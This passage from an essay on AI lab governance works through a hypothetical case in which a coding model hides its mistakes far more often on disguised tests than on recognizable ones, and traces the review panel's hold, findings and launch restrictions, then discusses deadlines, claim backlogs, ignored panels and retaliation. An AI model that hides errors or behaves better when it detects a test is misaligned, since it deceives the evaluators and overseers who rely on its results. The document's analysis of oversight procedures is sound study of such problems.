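The investigators start with the people who ran the test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may hold back from outside reviewers because they might share in the rewards of a launch or worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. The team has an outside member, so the chair tells everyone in writing that they may show the team anything relevant.

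Engineers then write a disguised version of the test that looks like ordinary customer work. By Friday they have finished 100 runs of each version. The model hid a mistake in three of the disguised runs and none of the standard ones. If the disguise made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the disguised runs about one time in eight, so this could easily be luck. The engineers need until Tuesday, the launch date, to complete enough runs, and the panel then needs a few days to hold the hearing and reach a finding. The chair puts the launch on hold for a week.

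A hold on the launch doesn't restrict use of the model inside the lab, where several hundred engineers have worked with it for a month. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies set up a board to decide who can use a new model internally and for what purpose. This lab has no such board, so the chair's notice also requires a person to approve any change the model makes to important systems during the week.

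The launch lead appeals that afternoon, and his objections are reasonable. He points out that three failures may be chance, that the model passed the test the lab's rules require, and that the lab has told customers the date. He also argues that if a few odd results can stop a launch, the lab will never launch anything on time.

Two independent directors hear him and the chair on Monday. The delay will cost $3.5 million and would avert an estimated $70 million of harm if the engineer is right, so it is worthwhile if the engineer is more than 5% likely to be right. The lowest estimate of that probability on the team is 20%. The directors let the hold stand, but they will extend it beyond a week only if the team brings them new evidence.

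By Tuesday the engineers have 500 runs of each version. The model hid a mistake in one standard run and 16 disguised ones, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Internal readouts suggest that it recognized most of the standard runs as tests and few of the disguised ones. The panel issues its findings on Friday:

| Statement | Finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
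| The model hides mistakes more often when a test looks like real work | Supported | The rate in customers' actual use, which may be higher or lower |
| The model would fail a disguised test | Supported, at 3.2% against a limit of 1% | Whether a different disguise would give a similar rate |
| The model passed only because it recognized the test | Cannot be settled now | The disguised tasks may also have been harder. An experiment to separate the two explanations would take three weeks and cost $200,000 |

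The panel recommends that the model not work unsupervised in customers' systems until the lab fixes the problem. The following Tuesday, an executive accepts the recommendation, agrees to fund the longer experiment, and launches the model a week late with unsupervised work switched off.

In the memo, the executive still calls the hold unnecessary, because the lab could have launched on time and switched the feature off later. The chair answers that customers would have used it for several days before anyone knew the failure rate. The panel keeps both opinions in the record. The lab gives the engineer the findings, the memo and the date of the next result. It also tells her who will check her performance ratings for signs of retaliation, and which outside authorities she can contact if she thinks the restriction is inadequate.

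### Deadlines and floods of claims

A slow procedure can miss a deadline. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator unavailable. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC agreed. Agency staff filed formal objections. Even a panel that met the 2023 directive's goal of 75 business days could have reported after the 62 days were over.

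The interim hold is meant to prevent this. Executives who hear of a claim might try to avoid the hold by launching sooner, so an urgent claim should automatically bar the lab from moving the launch to an earlier date once it is received. But the procedure can't help much if the claim arrives after the launch. A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's files, it can't recall the copies.

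Claims would also be delayed if too many arrived at once. A panel of 12 can form four teams, and an ordinary claim occupies a team for up to six weeks, so the panel could handle about 35 claims a year. That would be plenty for the NRC, where staff use the formal procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News, but a lab might receive 35 claims in the week before a controversial launch.

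The intake officer could combine claims that rest on the same evidence and ask the employees to choose a spokesperson. The NRC now checks whether it has already dealt with an issue, and ranks each new one by its importance for safety. A lab that did the same would probably rank welfare claims last, so it should reserve one of the four teams for them. It should also require different evidence for a second hold. Otherwise, ten employees with the same objection could take turns delaying a launch for three days each. If too many serious claims still arrive at once, some people will have to wait, and the lab should tell them how long.

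### If executives ignore the panel

Members of a purely advisory body can do little but resign when a company ignores them. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

A review has more influence if a project can't go ahead without it. At Stanford, researchers can't receive money from a major AI grant program until they have completed a review of their project's ethical and social effects. *ESR* (2021), a report by the people who designed the review, found that 58% of the researchers they surveyed or interviewed thought it had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again. They may have answered favorably out of politeness to colleagues, and nobody measured whether the projects did less harm.

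The panel's power to hold a launch until the board has read its finding works similarly. Executives can reject the advice, but they can't claim they never saw it, and they must give the directors their reasons. If the directors agree with the executives, the launch goes ahead, even if the panel was right. Outsiders could at least see from the annual figures how often launches go ahead against the panel's advice.

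A lab could also abolish the panel or stop appointing people who disagree with management, and no voluntary procedure can prevent that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges a similar problem with its own proposal, since a route to an outside body may be hard to establish while the arrangement is voluntary. A law could require labs to keep a panel and give notice before changing its rules.

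### Going public and stalling

Some employees will go public whatever the panel does. Blake Lemoine probably would have, and the researcher who wanted the training method stopped might too. But most people seem to raise concerns with their employer first, judging by the SEC figures cited in *Call on AI Companies*.

If an employee talks to a newspaper halfway through the process, the panel should still finish her case, because her conduct has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. If she published the lab's secrets, the lab may have a legitimate complaint, which people outside the dispute should handle. They should not treat a lawful report to an authority as a breach of confidentiality, and *SB 53* prohibits doing so for the disclosures it protects.

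A lab could also use the procedure to keep people quiet. A manager might tell an engineer that calling the attorney general before the panel finishes would be disloyal. His claim would contradict the receipt, but she might comply to keep her job. The lab should therefore treat any pressure to wait as retaliation.

An open case also doesn't suspend the lab's legal duties. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within set time limits, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. If the team investigating the coding model discovered such an incident, the lab would have to report it on time, even if the panel's finding was still a week away. The lab's spokespeople shouldn't cite an open case as evidence that a model is safe.

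These rules limit stalling but don't rule it out. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still take nine weeks, which may be long enough to complete a funding round before bad news comes out. An employee who believes people are in immediate danger should contact the authorities on the same day they contact the intake officer.
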